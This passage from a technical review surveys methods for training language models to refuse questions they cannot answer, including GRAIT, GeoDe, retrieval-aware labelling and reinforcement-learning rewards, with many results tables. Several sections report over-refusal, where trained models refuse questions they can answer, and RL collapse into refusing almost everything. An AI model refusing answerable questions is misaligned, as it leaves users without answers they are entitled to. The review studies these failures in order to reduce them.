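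Selecting by gradient also could not change the set of refusal examples much on MMLU. CRaFT counts 5,175 training questions on which LLaMA3-8B's correctness is below 0.5, and GRAIT uses 4,000 refusals, so it keeps about 77% of the unknown questions. A random choice of 4,000 would share about the same proportion of its questions with GRAIT's. Selection was much stricter for the known questions, where GRAIT kept about 1,000 of 8,867. Moving the correctness threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changed THS by only about a point, which also suggests that the exact set of refusals matters little here.

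The score fell to 20.9 without gradient selection, which seems to contradict this, but the paper says that version chose data as R-Tuning does, so it may also have dropped the preference for well-known answers. If so, that preference alone, which requires no gradients, could account for most of the gain on MMLU. Training on the best-known answers and randomly chosen refusals would settle the question. Gradients may matter more on TriviaQA, where GRAIT keeps only 8,000 of roughly 42,000 unknown questions, but the experiments with known questions don't cover that dataset.

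### The gray zone and how GeoDe removes it

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, select questions by the model's hidden states. Their method, GeoDe, uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a hidden state and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The probe is linear, so it divides the space of hidden states in two with a flat boundary. Known and unknown questions separate well far from this boundary but overlap near it, in a region that An and colleagues call the gray zone.

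GeoDe works as follows:

1. Set aside 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, have the model answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden state in the model's last layer, either at the end of the question or at the end of the model's answer. Fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from this state *x*, as σ(w · x + b).
3. For each of the other 77,622 training questions, calculate the signed distance from the boundary, d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of *w*.
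4. Keep the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary on either side.
5. Treat questions with a positive distance as known and pair them with the correct answer. Pair the others with "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the starting model on this set for three epochs.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −1, a question with hidden state (1, 0.5) has a distance of (3 + 2 − 1)/5 = 0.8. A question with hidden state (0.5, −0.1) has a distance of (1.5 − 0.4 − 1)/5 = 0.02. Both count as known, but the second is much closer to the boundary, so GeoDe would probably drop it.

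Reading the state at the end of the question takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer the 77,622 questions. But the labels come from the probe, so they can be wrong. If the probe marks an unknown question as known, GeoDe trains the model on a fact it lacks, the kind of training Kaplan and colleagues found damaging.

### GeoDe's results

The measure is An and Xu's combined F1 score for answering known questions and refusing unknown ones. "Probe labels" uses the probe's labels without filtering by distance.

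| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (held out) | SciQ (held out) | SimpleQA (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| | Probe labels, question state | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| | GeoDe, question state | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| | Probe labels, answer state | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
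| | GeoDe, answer state | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| | Probe labels, question state | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| | GeoDe, question state | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| | Probe labels, answer state | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| | GeoDe, answer state | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

These rows show the effects of the labels and the filter separately. Replacing R-Tuning's labels with the probe's raised the score by only 0.4 points on average, and lowered it about as often as it raised it. Adding the distance filter raised the score in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. The gain was as large on the held-out datasets as on TriviaQA, which is an encouraging sign that it transfers. GeoDe also beat R-Tuning in seven of eight comparisons with smaller Qwen3 models.

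Llama3-8B would score about 49 on Natural Questions by refusing half the questions at random, so 64.0 is less impressive than it looks. THS would correct for this, but the paper doesn't report the rates of correct and wrong answers needed to calculate it for these tests.

It does give them for a test in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. R-Tuning's THS on this test is 31.8. The filter lowered THS from 35.2 to 28.8 with question states but raised it from 25.4 to 33.1 with answer states. The unfiltered probe with question states therefore has the best THS, although GeoDe with answer states has the best combined F1 score. The filter's benefit is less consistent here than it appears in the main table.

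### Cleaner labels or easier questions

An and colleagues attribute the gain to removing noisy labels, such as those from lucky guesses. As evidence, they trained Qwen3-8B on questions at three distances from the boundary. With question states, the model trained on the farthest quarter scored 77.6 on TriviaQA and 61.6 on Natural Questions, compared with 74.6 and 58.4 for a middle quarter and 73.2 and 58.0 for the nearest quarter.

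This experiment changes two things at once, because the probe that measures the distance also supplies the labels. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, its ability to tell known from unknown was below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The nearest quarter may have done badly because its labels were poor, and not because borderline questions make poor training examples. Labelling the same questions by ten sampled answers would separate the two explanations. (The equivalent figures for answer states are less useful, since all six for the middle quarter are identical to those for unfiltered probe labels, which looks like a copying error.)

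GeoDe can be compared with a stricter version of R-Tuning that uses no probe. This version samples ten answers to each question and keeps only questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. It scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, while ordinary R-Tuning scored 75.0 and 58.7. It achieved nearly half of GeoDe's improvement with question states, and matched or beat GeoDe with answer states. Dropping the mixed questions both makes labels more reliable and removes borderline questions, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two matters.

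The ratio of refusals to answers may also have contributed. GeoDe doesn't fix the share of refusals, so the farthest quarter may contain a different share than a random sample. In a separate experiment with 20,000 training examples, An and colleagues found that raising the share of answers increased both correct and wrong answers, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ. Repeating the distance comparison with equal numbers of refusals would test this explanation.

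*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of long answers, compared filtering by hidden states with random filtering. A model wrote biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, and the study removed the claims that a probe of the model's hidden states classified as false. Training on the remaining text raised Mistral-7B's share of supported claims in biographies from 29.6% to 76.6%. Keeping the same number of claims at random raised it to 53.4%, so about half of the gain came from training on shorter texts, whichever claims they contained.

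In that study, filtering with the hidden-state probe beat filtering by Wikipedia articles by an average of 5.2 points for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B when the training and test questions covered the same subject. The average lead fell to 2.4 points when they covered different subjects.

### The cost of dropping borderline questions

A refusal method is most useful on questions that the model may or may not get right. GRAIT and GeoDe both remove many of these questions from training. Their test sets still contain them, but neither paper reports results by how borderline the questions are, so the higher scores could come entirely from easier cases.

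GRAIT compared keeping only the best-known questions with choosing known questions at random. For LLaMA3-8B, the stricter choice reduced correct answers by 11.0 per 100 questions on MMLU and wrong answers by 13.6. On ARC-c, it reduced correct answers by 8.5 and wrong answers by 6.9. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the stricter choice helped slightly on MMLU and hurt slightly on ARC-c. It would be clearly better where wrong answers do much more harm than that.

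*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* reports that including facts a model only sometimes recalls in fine-tuning helps it handle similar facts later. But when Asaria and colleagues gave more weight to the questions a model was least confident about, while still training it to answer them, its rate of wrong answers didn't improve in a test on 250 questions.

GeoDe's results suggest that a filter can be too strict. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% of questions lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 77.6 to 68.1 on TriviaQA and from 61.6 to 52.6 on Natural Questions. An and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller training set, but 6.25% is about 4,850 questions, nearly as many as GRAIT used for MMLU. The questions it kept may have been so easy to classify that the model learned little about where to start refusing. Training on 4,850 questions at different distances would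 test this.

Yang and colleagues' MULTISAMPLE and Cheng and colleagues' HIR use graded labels instead of dropping borderline questions. No published study compares GRAIT or GeoDe with these methods at the same refusal rate and reports results for borderline questions separately.

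## Refusal training when documents are retrieved

Most of the methods so far label a question by whether the model can answer it from memory. Many systems also search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents can change which questions the model can answer, so a label based on the question alone can be wrong from the start, even if training never makes it outdated.

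Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, give two examples. A model that can't recall who won the 2022 Citrus Bowl should still answer if the search finds a report of Kentucky's win. A model that knows when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended may refuse to answer if the search finds only an article about bobsleigh. Of the four possible combinations, only one calls for a refusal:

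| | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Answer | Answer from memory |
| **Model doesn't know it** | Answer from the documents | Refuse |

Refusal labels assigned by testing the model without documents are wrong when only the retrieved documents contain the answer, because they teach the model to refuse a question whose answer is in the prompt. The labels are right when the model can answer the question but the documents don't contain the answer. Even then, training on questions without documents doesn't teach the model to ignore irrelevant ones.

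### R-Tuning and in-context fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on factual questions in Chinese. They treated a question as known if the model answered it reliably enough without documents, and about half of the questions met this standard. Their version of R-Tuning replaced the answers to unknown questions with refusals, and it also used no documents.

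In-context fine-tuning puts documents in the training prompts too. Zhou and colleagues compared four variants, all built from the same questions:

- *Irrelevant only*: every document is irrelevant. The target is the correct answer if the model knows it and a refusal if it doesn't.
- *Helpful only*: every document is helpful, and the target is always the correct answer.
- *Mixed*: each prompt contains both helpful and irrelevant documents, and the target is always the correct answer.
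- *Combined*: the training set joins the "irrelevant only" and "mixed" examples.

The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published rates, except for "known, refused", which is a percentage of known questions. The helpful condition has one helpful document and nine irrelevant ones.

| Training | No documents: correct | Wrong | Ten irrelevant: correct | Wrong | Known, refused | One helpful: correct | Wrong | Refused |
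|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 57.3 | 10.7 | 53.0 | 35.5 | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 32.0 | 49.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 67.8 | 79.3 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Irrelevant only | 40.3 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 64.3 | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| Helpful only | 44.3 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Mixed | 44.0 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 82.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Combined | 40.7 | 57.7 | 41.0 | 53.0 | 2.0 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 0 |

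When given irrelevant documents, the untrained model began to refuse 35.5% of the questions it knew, and its wrong answers to known questions rose from 21.7% to 50.0%.

R-Tuning nearly doubled the share of known questions that the model refused, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it makes over-refusal worse. But the share of those questions answered wrongly fell by about as many percentage points, from 50.0% to 18.4%, so the extra refusals mostly replaced errors. The model had known these answers without documents but could no longer give them when the prompt included irrelevant documents.

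They also conclude that in-context fine-tuning reduces over-refusal. The helpful-only and mixed variants did this by never refusing, and more than half of their answers were wrong when the documents were irrelevant. Only the irrelevant-only variant learned to refuse selectively. With irrelevant documents, it gave three times as many correct answers as the untrained model and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

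When one document was helpful, however, the irrelevant-only variant did about as badly as a model refusing at random. It refused 23% of the questions, which removed 22 points of correct answers and only 1 point of wrong ones. It had been trained on labels suited to prompts without the answer, and it kept following them when the answer was there. The published refusal scores partly hide this problem because they use labels based on the question without any documents, and so count 62% of these refusals as proper. Zhou and colleagues advise caution with those scores for the same reason.

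The combined variant's training data had suitable targets for both situations, but the model refused only 6% of questions when every document was irrelevant. Joining the two training sets halves the share of refusals, which may have left too few for the model to learn from. Training a version on a larger share of refusals would test this.

These results probably come from RGB, a dataset designed for testing, in which case they are held-out results. The rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

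Documents also affect agreement between sampled answers, which some methods use as a label. For Llama 3.1 8B on English questions, Zhou and colleagues measured the average squared gap between agreement and correctness, where 0 is perfect. It was 0.127 without documents, 0.026 with one helpful document and 0.192 with irrelevant ones, so agreement labels are least reliable when the search fails.

A developer can also handle bad documents after training. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without documents, then used the difference to decide whether to rely on the documents, answer from memory or refuse. With irrelevant documents, this rule raised the irrelevant-only model's share of correct answers and proper refusals from 62.0% to 72.9%. The test included no helpful documents, so it can't show whether the rule would discard them too.

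### How Divide-Then-Align builds its pairs

Developers often fine-tune models for retrieval much as in the mixed variant, with some irrelevant documents in the prompt and the correct answer as the target. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, tested three such models and found that two of them never refused a question. Their method adds refusals in a second round of training:

1. Take questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (another set of factual questions), and retrieve three Wikipedia passages for each.
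2. Sample ten answers without the passages. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all ten are correct.
3. Ask GPT-4o whether the passages contain or directly imply the answer. In a check of 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of three people 93% of the time, compared with 76% for text matching.
4. Sort the questions into the four combinations and build preference pairs for each.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO. Add the SFT loss on the better replies and a smaller loss for predicting which combination a question belongs to.

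| Who has the answer | Better reply | Worse replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Model only | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answer given with the passages |
| Passages only | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| Neither | Refusal | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

Sun and colleagues think rewarding unsupported correct answers would encourage guessing, so their pairs, unlike Cheng and colleagues', mark a correct answer as the worse reply when neither source has the answer. The test of knowledge is as strict as the Idk dataset's, so the pairs risk training the model to stop giving answers it usually gets right. By this standard, Llama 2 7B knows only 7% of the Natural Questions test set.

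### Results on familiar and held-out questions

The main test uses 3,000 questions from the same three datasets as the training data, so it doesn't measure performance on unseen datasets. The table below is calculated from the published rates. "Other answers" are mostly wrong, but they include any correct answers to questions in the "neither" group, since Sun and colleagues count those answers as failures. The Truthful Helpfulness Scores (THS) are therefore approximate. Random refusal scores 0 on this scale.

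| Model | Correct, before → after | Other answers, before → after | Refused, before → after | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 → 41.9 | 53.8 → 22.1 | 0 → 36.0 | 23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.6 → 49.3 | 48.4 → 26.2 | 0 → 24.5 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1 → 45.7 | 52.7 → 22.2 | 4.2 → 32.1 | 28 |

These gains are large, and the loss of correct answers is small. However, 38% of the 7B model's refusals were over-refusals, on questions where the model or the passages had the answer.

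SFT on the same data did less well. The 7B model refused 64% of the questions and had a THS of about 15. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut its refusals to 29% but raised the THS only to about 16. The preference pairs therefore seem to have improved which questions the model refused, as well as how many.

When trained with DPO but without the SFT loss, the model refused fewer than 2% of the questions. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when their DPO model failed to produce the full refusal sentence. Leaving out training questions that only the model could answer reduced its accuracy on such questions from 68.9% to 47.9%, and leaving out the "neither" group removed refusals entirely.

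The results also depended heavily on the training settings. Sun and colleagues describe a training set of 10,000 pairs, but their main result for Llama 2 7B matches a run with 5,000. Using 10,000 lowered the share of questions handled properly from 64.1% to 56.2%, which they attribute to noisier data. Raising the proportion of refusal examples from 70% to 90% lowered that share to 51.1%. They don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing these settings, so the main results may be somewhat too high.

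The clearest held-out test uses HotpotQA's multi-passage questions.

| Llama 2 7B on HotpotQA | Correct | Other answers | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Divide-Then-Align | 26.7 | 73.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the three original datasets | 18.3 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 9 |
| Trained on HotpotQA | 31.4 | 31.7 | 36.9 | 20 |

Training on other datasets gave a little under half the benefit of training on HotpotQA itself. The transferred model still chose its refusals better than chance, but it lost almost a third of its correct answers. Sun and colleagues also report an improvement on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but they don't make clear whether they trained on it.

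### US-Tuning for answers from a passage

Some systems should answer only from the passage supplied, even if the model could answer from its training. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) introduced US-Tuning for this case. The prompt instructs the model to use only the passage and to reply "Not Provided" if the passage is insufficient. The correct label therefore depends on the passage alone and is the same for every model.

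The unanswerable examples were built from ASQA, a dataset that splits ambiguous questions into more specific ones, each with its own passage. Swapping the passages pairs each question with a passage that is closely related but doesn't answer it. For example, a question about who discovered and explained the photoelectric effect in 1887 is paired with a passage about Einstein's 1905 explanation.

US-Tuning has two stages. The first uses 1,292 examples to train the model to classify passages as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The second uses 300 answerable HotpotQA questions, with an extra instruction in each prompt, such as one about the length or tense of the reply. GPT-4 writes the target replies and revises them until they follow every instruction.

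| Llama 2 7B | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.3 | 58.3 |
| Stage one only | 52.4 | 84.4 |
| Stage one, then ordinary HotpotQA training | 77.0 | 20.9 |
| Stage two only | 84.8 | 59.0 |
| Both stages | 79.7 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 79.6 | 83.6 |

Ordinary training after stage one cut refusals of unanswerable questions from 84.4% to 20.9%, well below the untrained model's rate. Li and colleagues argue that the model learned to ignore the "Not Provided" instruction because the instruction never applied to the training questions. Another test supports this explanation. When asked to tag each answer as sufficient or insufficient, the same model still identified 66.7% of the unanswerable cases, so it could often detect them even though it usually didn't refuse.

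With both stages, wrong answers to answerable questions fell from 8.5% to 1.4%, while refusals of these questions rose from 12.2% to 18.9%. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose more for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B (from 2.8% to 40.3%) than for Mistral 7B (from 63.0% to 75.3%) or Gemma 2 9B (from 74.1% to 81.2%).

Stage one and the main test both use ASQA with the same kind of swapped passage, so these results are little evidence of whether the training transfers to other data. Li and colleagues also tested the Llama model on 113 questions from RealtimeQA, a held-out set of questions about current events. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 36.7% to 56.0%, but correct answers to answerable ones fell from 88.7% to 71.8%, so most of the change was a greater tendency to refuse questions of either kind.

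### Setting labels under the conditions of use

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether labels should take documents into account. They repeated their training of Llama 2 7B with labels based on only one source of knowledge.

| Labels based on | Correct | Other answers | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | 41.9 | 22.1 | 36.0 | 23 |
| Passages alone | 32.5 | 19.2 | 48.3 | 16 |
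| Model alone | 21.5 | 28.9 | 49.6 | −3 |

Most refusal methods use labels based on the model alone. These labels did no better than random refusal once the system supplied passages. This is strong evidence for setting labels under the conditions in which the model will be used, though it comes from one model and familiar datasets.

Training on bare questions can still help in such a system. Li and colleagues tested a model trained with *Alignment for Honesty* on their passages, and it refused 61.1% of the unanswerable questions. After stage two of US-Tuning, it refused 80.8%. Stage two alone barely changed the refusals of a model without the earlier training, so that training had probably taught the honesty model something useful that it didn't apply to passages at first. The comparison is rough because the untrained model has 7B parameters, while other tables in the paper list the honesty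 model as a 13B one.

How often a model admits that it lacks an answer also depends on the search system. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to the game Minecraft after the date of the documents. On average, the models admitted that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. When the models could request further searches, the rate fell to 46.4%. In a comparison of 11 models, supplying ten passages instead of five lowered the rate from 56.8% to 51.7%. Developers who change how their system searches therefore have reason to check the labels again.

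Labels that consider only the documents can also cause severe over-refusal. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to answer only from retrieved documents. It refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its starting model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, even though the search had found the right passage for 91% of them.

A more direct way to set labels would be to sample the model's answers with the retrieved documents in the prompt. Divide-Then-Align instead assumes that a model can use an answer wherever it appears. Before this training, Llama 2 7B correctly answered only 61.7% of the questions whose answers were only in the passages. Sampled labels would mark many of the others unknown and teach the model to refuse them. Divide-Then-Align is meant to teach it to read the passages better, but accuracy on these questions fell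 to 52.8% after training. Training the same model separately with each kind of label would show whether sampled labels lose fewer correct answers.

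## Reinforcement learning that scores each new answer

Most of the methods described so far label the questions a model should refuse before training begins. Reinforcement learning can work without these stored labels. The model answers a question during training, with documents in the prompt if it will have them when deployed, and the trainer scores the reply as correct, wrong or refused. A three-valued reward is simpler than KARL's because a refusal earns the same amount whether or not the model knows the answer.

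### When refusing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns *r* and a wrong answer earns −1, with *r* between −1 and 1. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Answering therefore pays better than refusing when 2p − 1 > r, or

p > (1 + r) / 2.

When the reward for refusing, r, is 0, as in the rule-based PPO baseline of 2024, answering and refusing earn the same on average if the model has a 50% chance of being right. When r is −0.5, this break-even point falls to 25%. A model with a 30% chance of being right then earns −0.4 on average by answering and −0.5 by refusing, so it should guess.

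Some developers fix the refusal reward at 0 and vary the penalty for errors instead. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a wrong answer earns −λ, which puts the break-even point at λ/(1 + λ). The suggested values of λ are 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which give break-even points of 50% and 99%. The two forms are equivalent when λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

The trainer still needs an answer key, but it doesn't rely on fixed labels of what the model knows, which can become outdated. If the model learns the answer to a question halfway through training, its answers to that question start to receive a reward of 1, and refusing becomes the worse choice.

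However, training may not produce the behaviour that the break-even rule describes, even though that behaviour would score highest. The model has to try both answering and refusing, because training can't reward refusals if the model never refuses, and can't show which questions it could have answered if it always does.

### How GRPO compares replies to one question

Most of this work uses *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to one question, and each reply's *advantage* is

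A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose r = 0 and a group of eight contains two correct answers, two refusals and four wrong answers. The rewards sum to −2, so their mean is −0.25, and their standard deviation is √(6/8 − 0.25²), or 0.83. A refusal's advantage is (0 + 0.25)/0.83, or 0.30.

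| Group of eight replies | Correct: advantage | Refused: advantage | Wrong: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 refused, 4 wrong | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 correct, 2 refused, 2 wrong | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 1 refused, 7 wrong | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 refused | – | 0 | – |

By the break-even rule, with the group's own accuracy in place of *p*, a refusal's advantage is positive when that accuracy is below the break-even point and negative when it is above. In the top row, 33% of the attempted answers are correct, which is below 50%, so training encourages refusal. In the next row, 67% are correct, so training discourages refusal. With r = −0.5, the break-even point would be 25%, and refusals in the top row would have a negative advantage, −0.15.

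A two-valued reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else removes this signal because refusals score the same as errors. Any group with a correct answer then makes refusal less likely, and the model learns nothing from a group without one.

Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a group containing only refusals and wrong answers has the same advantages for every value of *r* above −1. The refusal in the third row has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the equivalent problem for a model that rarely answers in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a group of *G* replies contains one answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective break-even point is therefore a 50% chance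 of being right. With a penalty of 4.5 it should be 82%, so the model learns to answer questions between 50% and 82% that it should refuse.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. It trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and held out Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, marked the answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering without documents. The Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) is calculated from the published rates. The prompt allowed the model to refuse even before training.

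| Dataset | Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 0 |
| | Two-valued reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | −8.7 |
| | TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| Natural Questions (held out) | None | 43.9 | 49.2 | 6.9 | 0 |
| | Two-valued reward | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | TruthRL | 43.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA (held out) | None | 34.0 | 53.9 | 12.1 | 0 |
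| | Two-valued reward | 40.2 | 59.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| | TruthRL | 33.2 | 18.9 | 47.9 | 21.3 |
| MuSiQue (held out) | None | 10.5 | 64.7 | 24.8 | 0 |
| | Two-valued reward | 16.4 | 83.6 | 0 | 2.8 |
| | TruthRL | 8.2 | 16.0 | 75.8 | 5.6 |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, TruthRL removed a large share of the wrong answers and kept almost all the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost slightly more of its correct answers. On Natural Questions, its correct answers fell from 27.7% to 23.5% and its wrong answers from 60.1% to 25.0%.

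When Llama had documents, TruthRL also raised its accuracy on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. Refusing reduced correct answers the most on MuSiQue. With documents, the two-valued reward produced 26.1% correct and 73.7% wrong answers on that dataset, while TruthRL produced 15.0% and 15.9%. For every 100 questions, TruthRL gave about 58 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer correct ones.

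Wei and colleagues also varied the refusal reward on CRAG with documents.

| Refusal reward | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

They recommend a refusal reward of 0, based on the correct rate minus the wrong rate. That measure gives correct answers, wrong answers and refusals the same values as the 0 setting does, so it favours that setting. If a refusal were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The model trained with 0 also has the highest THS, but by only 2 points.

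Wei and colleagues found that adding stored labels to the three-valued reward made the results worse. They labelled a question unknown if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. On those questions, a refusal earned 1 and any other reply earned −1, even a correct answer the model had since learned. The correct rate minus the wrong rate fell from 37.2 to 32.7 on CRAG and from 25.6 to 23.2 on average over the four datasets. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched the model, but the larger reward for refusing could also have contributed.

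The method depends heavily on accurate marking. When a text-matching rule replaced the language model as judge during training, the model got no questions right, answered 3.6% wrongly and refused the rest. Text matching gives a reward of −1 to correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering probably earned a lower average reward than refusing on almost every question.

### Small changes in the refusal reward

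In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found much sharper changes in two smaller models. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the medical exam questions in MedMCQA and trained the models with GRPO on about 8,000 examples. Before training, and without the extra option, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B 67.5%.

| Refusal reward | Break-even point | Granite: correct | Wrong | Refused | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Refused |
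|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Granite switched from answering nearly everything to refusing most questions when the break-even point rose above its average accuracy. Qwen, whose average accuracy was above all four break-even points, never stopped answering. This suggests that the models partly learned one policy for the whole dataset instead of judging each question separately.

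*Honesty Is a Race* uses the same comparison to predict how training will end. In its experiment on school maths problems, an answer earned a reward only if it was correct, while "I don't know" always earned a smaller reward. The predicted switch between answering and giving up came where the break-even accuracy, at which both choices earn the same on average, equalled the model's average accuracy before training, 70.1%. Across this and six other set-ups, the model never ended up giving up in a run where answering earned more on average at the start.

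But average accuracy doesn't explain everything. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite using SFT with R-Tuning's labels before reinforcement learning. It then refused only 4% to 8% of MedMCQA questions at every setting from −0.5 to 0.1. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

The exploration problem was clear on open-ended maths questions. Before this training, Granite refused in only 0.03% of its replies when allowed to, so eight replies to each of 8,000 questions would contain about 19 refusals. After training with a refusal reward of −0.25, it got 66% of the questions right and 34% wrong, and refused none.

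SFT before reinforcement learning can supply the missing refusals. Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then used reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.5. On the maths problems, the trained model answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and refused 39%. Using R-Tuning's labels for the SFT stage gave a worse result, with 21.3% correct, 33.7% wrong and 44.4% refused.

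This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that randomly assigned refusals don't teach a model which questions it knows. But here reinforcement learning came afterwards and could reward refusals where they were useful. After SFT with R-Tuning's labels, the model refused about 60% of the time, compared with 30% for random labels, and Jha and colleagues think it couldn't recover from refusing so often. No one has compared the two kinds of labels at an equal share of refusals.

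### Why refusals can spread to known questions

A model trained to refuse hard questions could also start refusing easy ones. Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering every question would lose reward on average. The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, which committed it to answering or refusing.

On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run where the hard questions contributed no reward signal, so the signal from those questions had caused the model to refuse questions it could answer.

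Recovery is slow because the model rarely answers. If it answers with probability *a*, the average push from the reward is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks by the same factor, so it does little to bring the model back. A 7B model collapsed within ten steps and started answering again only after more than 6,000.

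TruthRL didn't collapse in this way. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty of 1 already puts the break-even point at 50%, so dividing by the standard deviation can't move it. They also suggest that TruthRL's training data may have made answering profitable on average. That second explanation is doubtful for the tests without documents, where even the model trained only for accuracy got 42.8% of CRAG right, which is below the break-even point. TruthRL's models also reasoned step by step before answering or refusing, while Che and colleagues tested only models that had to choose with their first word.

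Changing the reward during training may help. *Honesty Is a Race* proposes starting with a high reward for the harder kind of answer and cutting it once the model has improved. On logic puzzles, models trained this way still attempted the harder kind of answer at least 67% of the time. When the final rewards were used from the start, the rate fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. BAPO similarly delays its refusal reward.

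### UCPO's changing refusal reward

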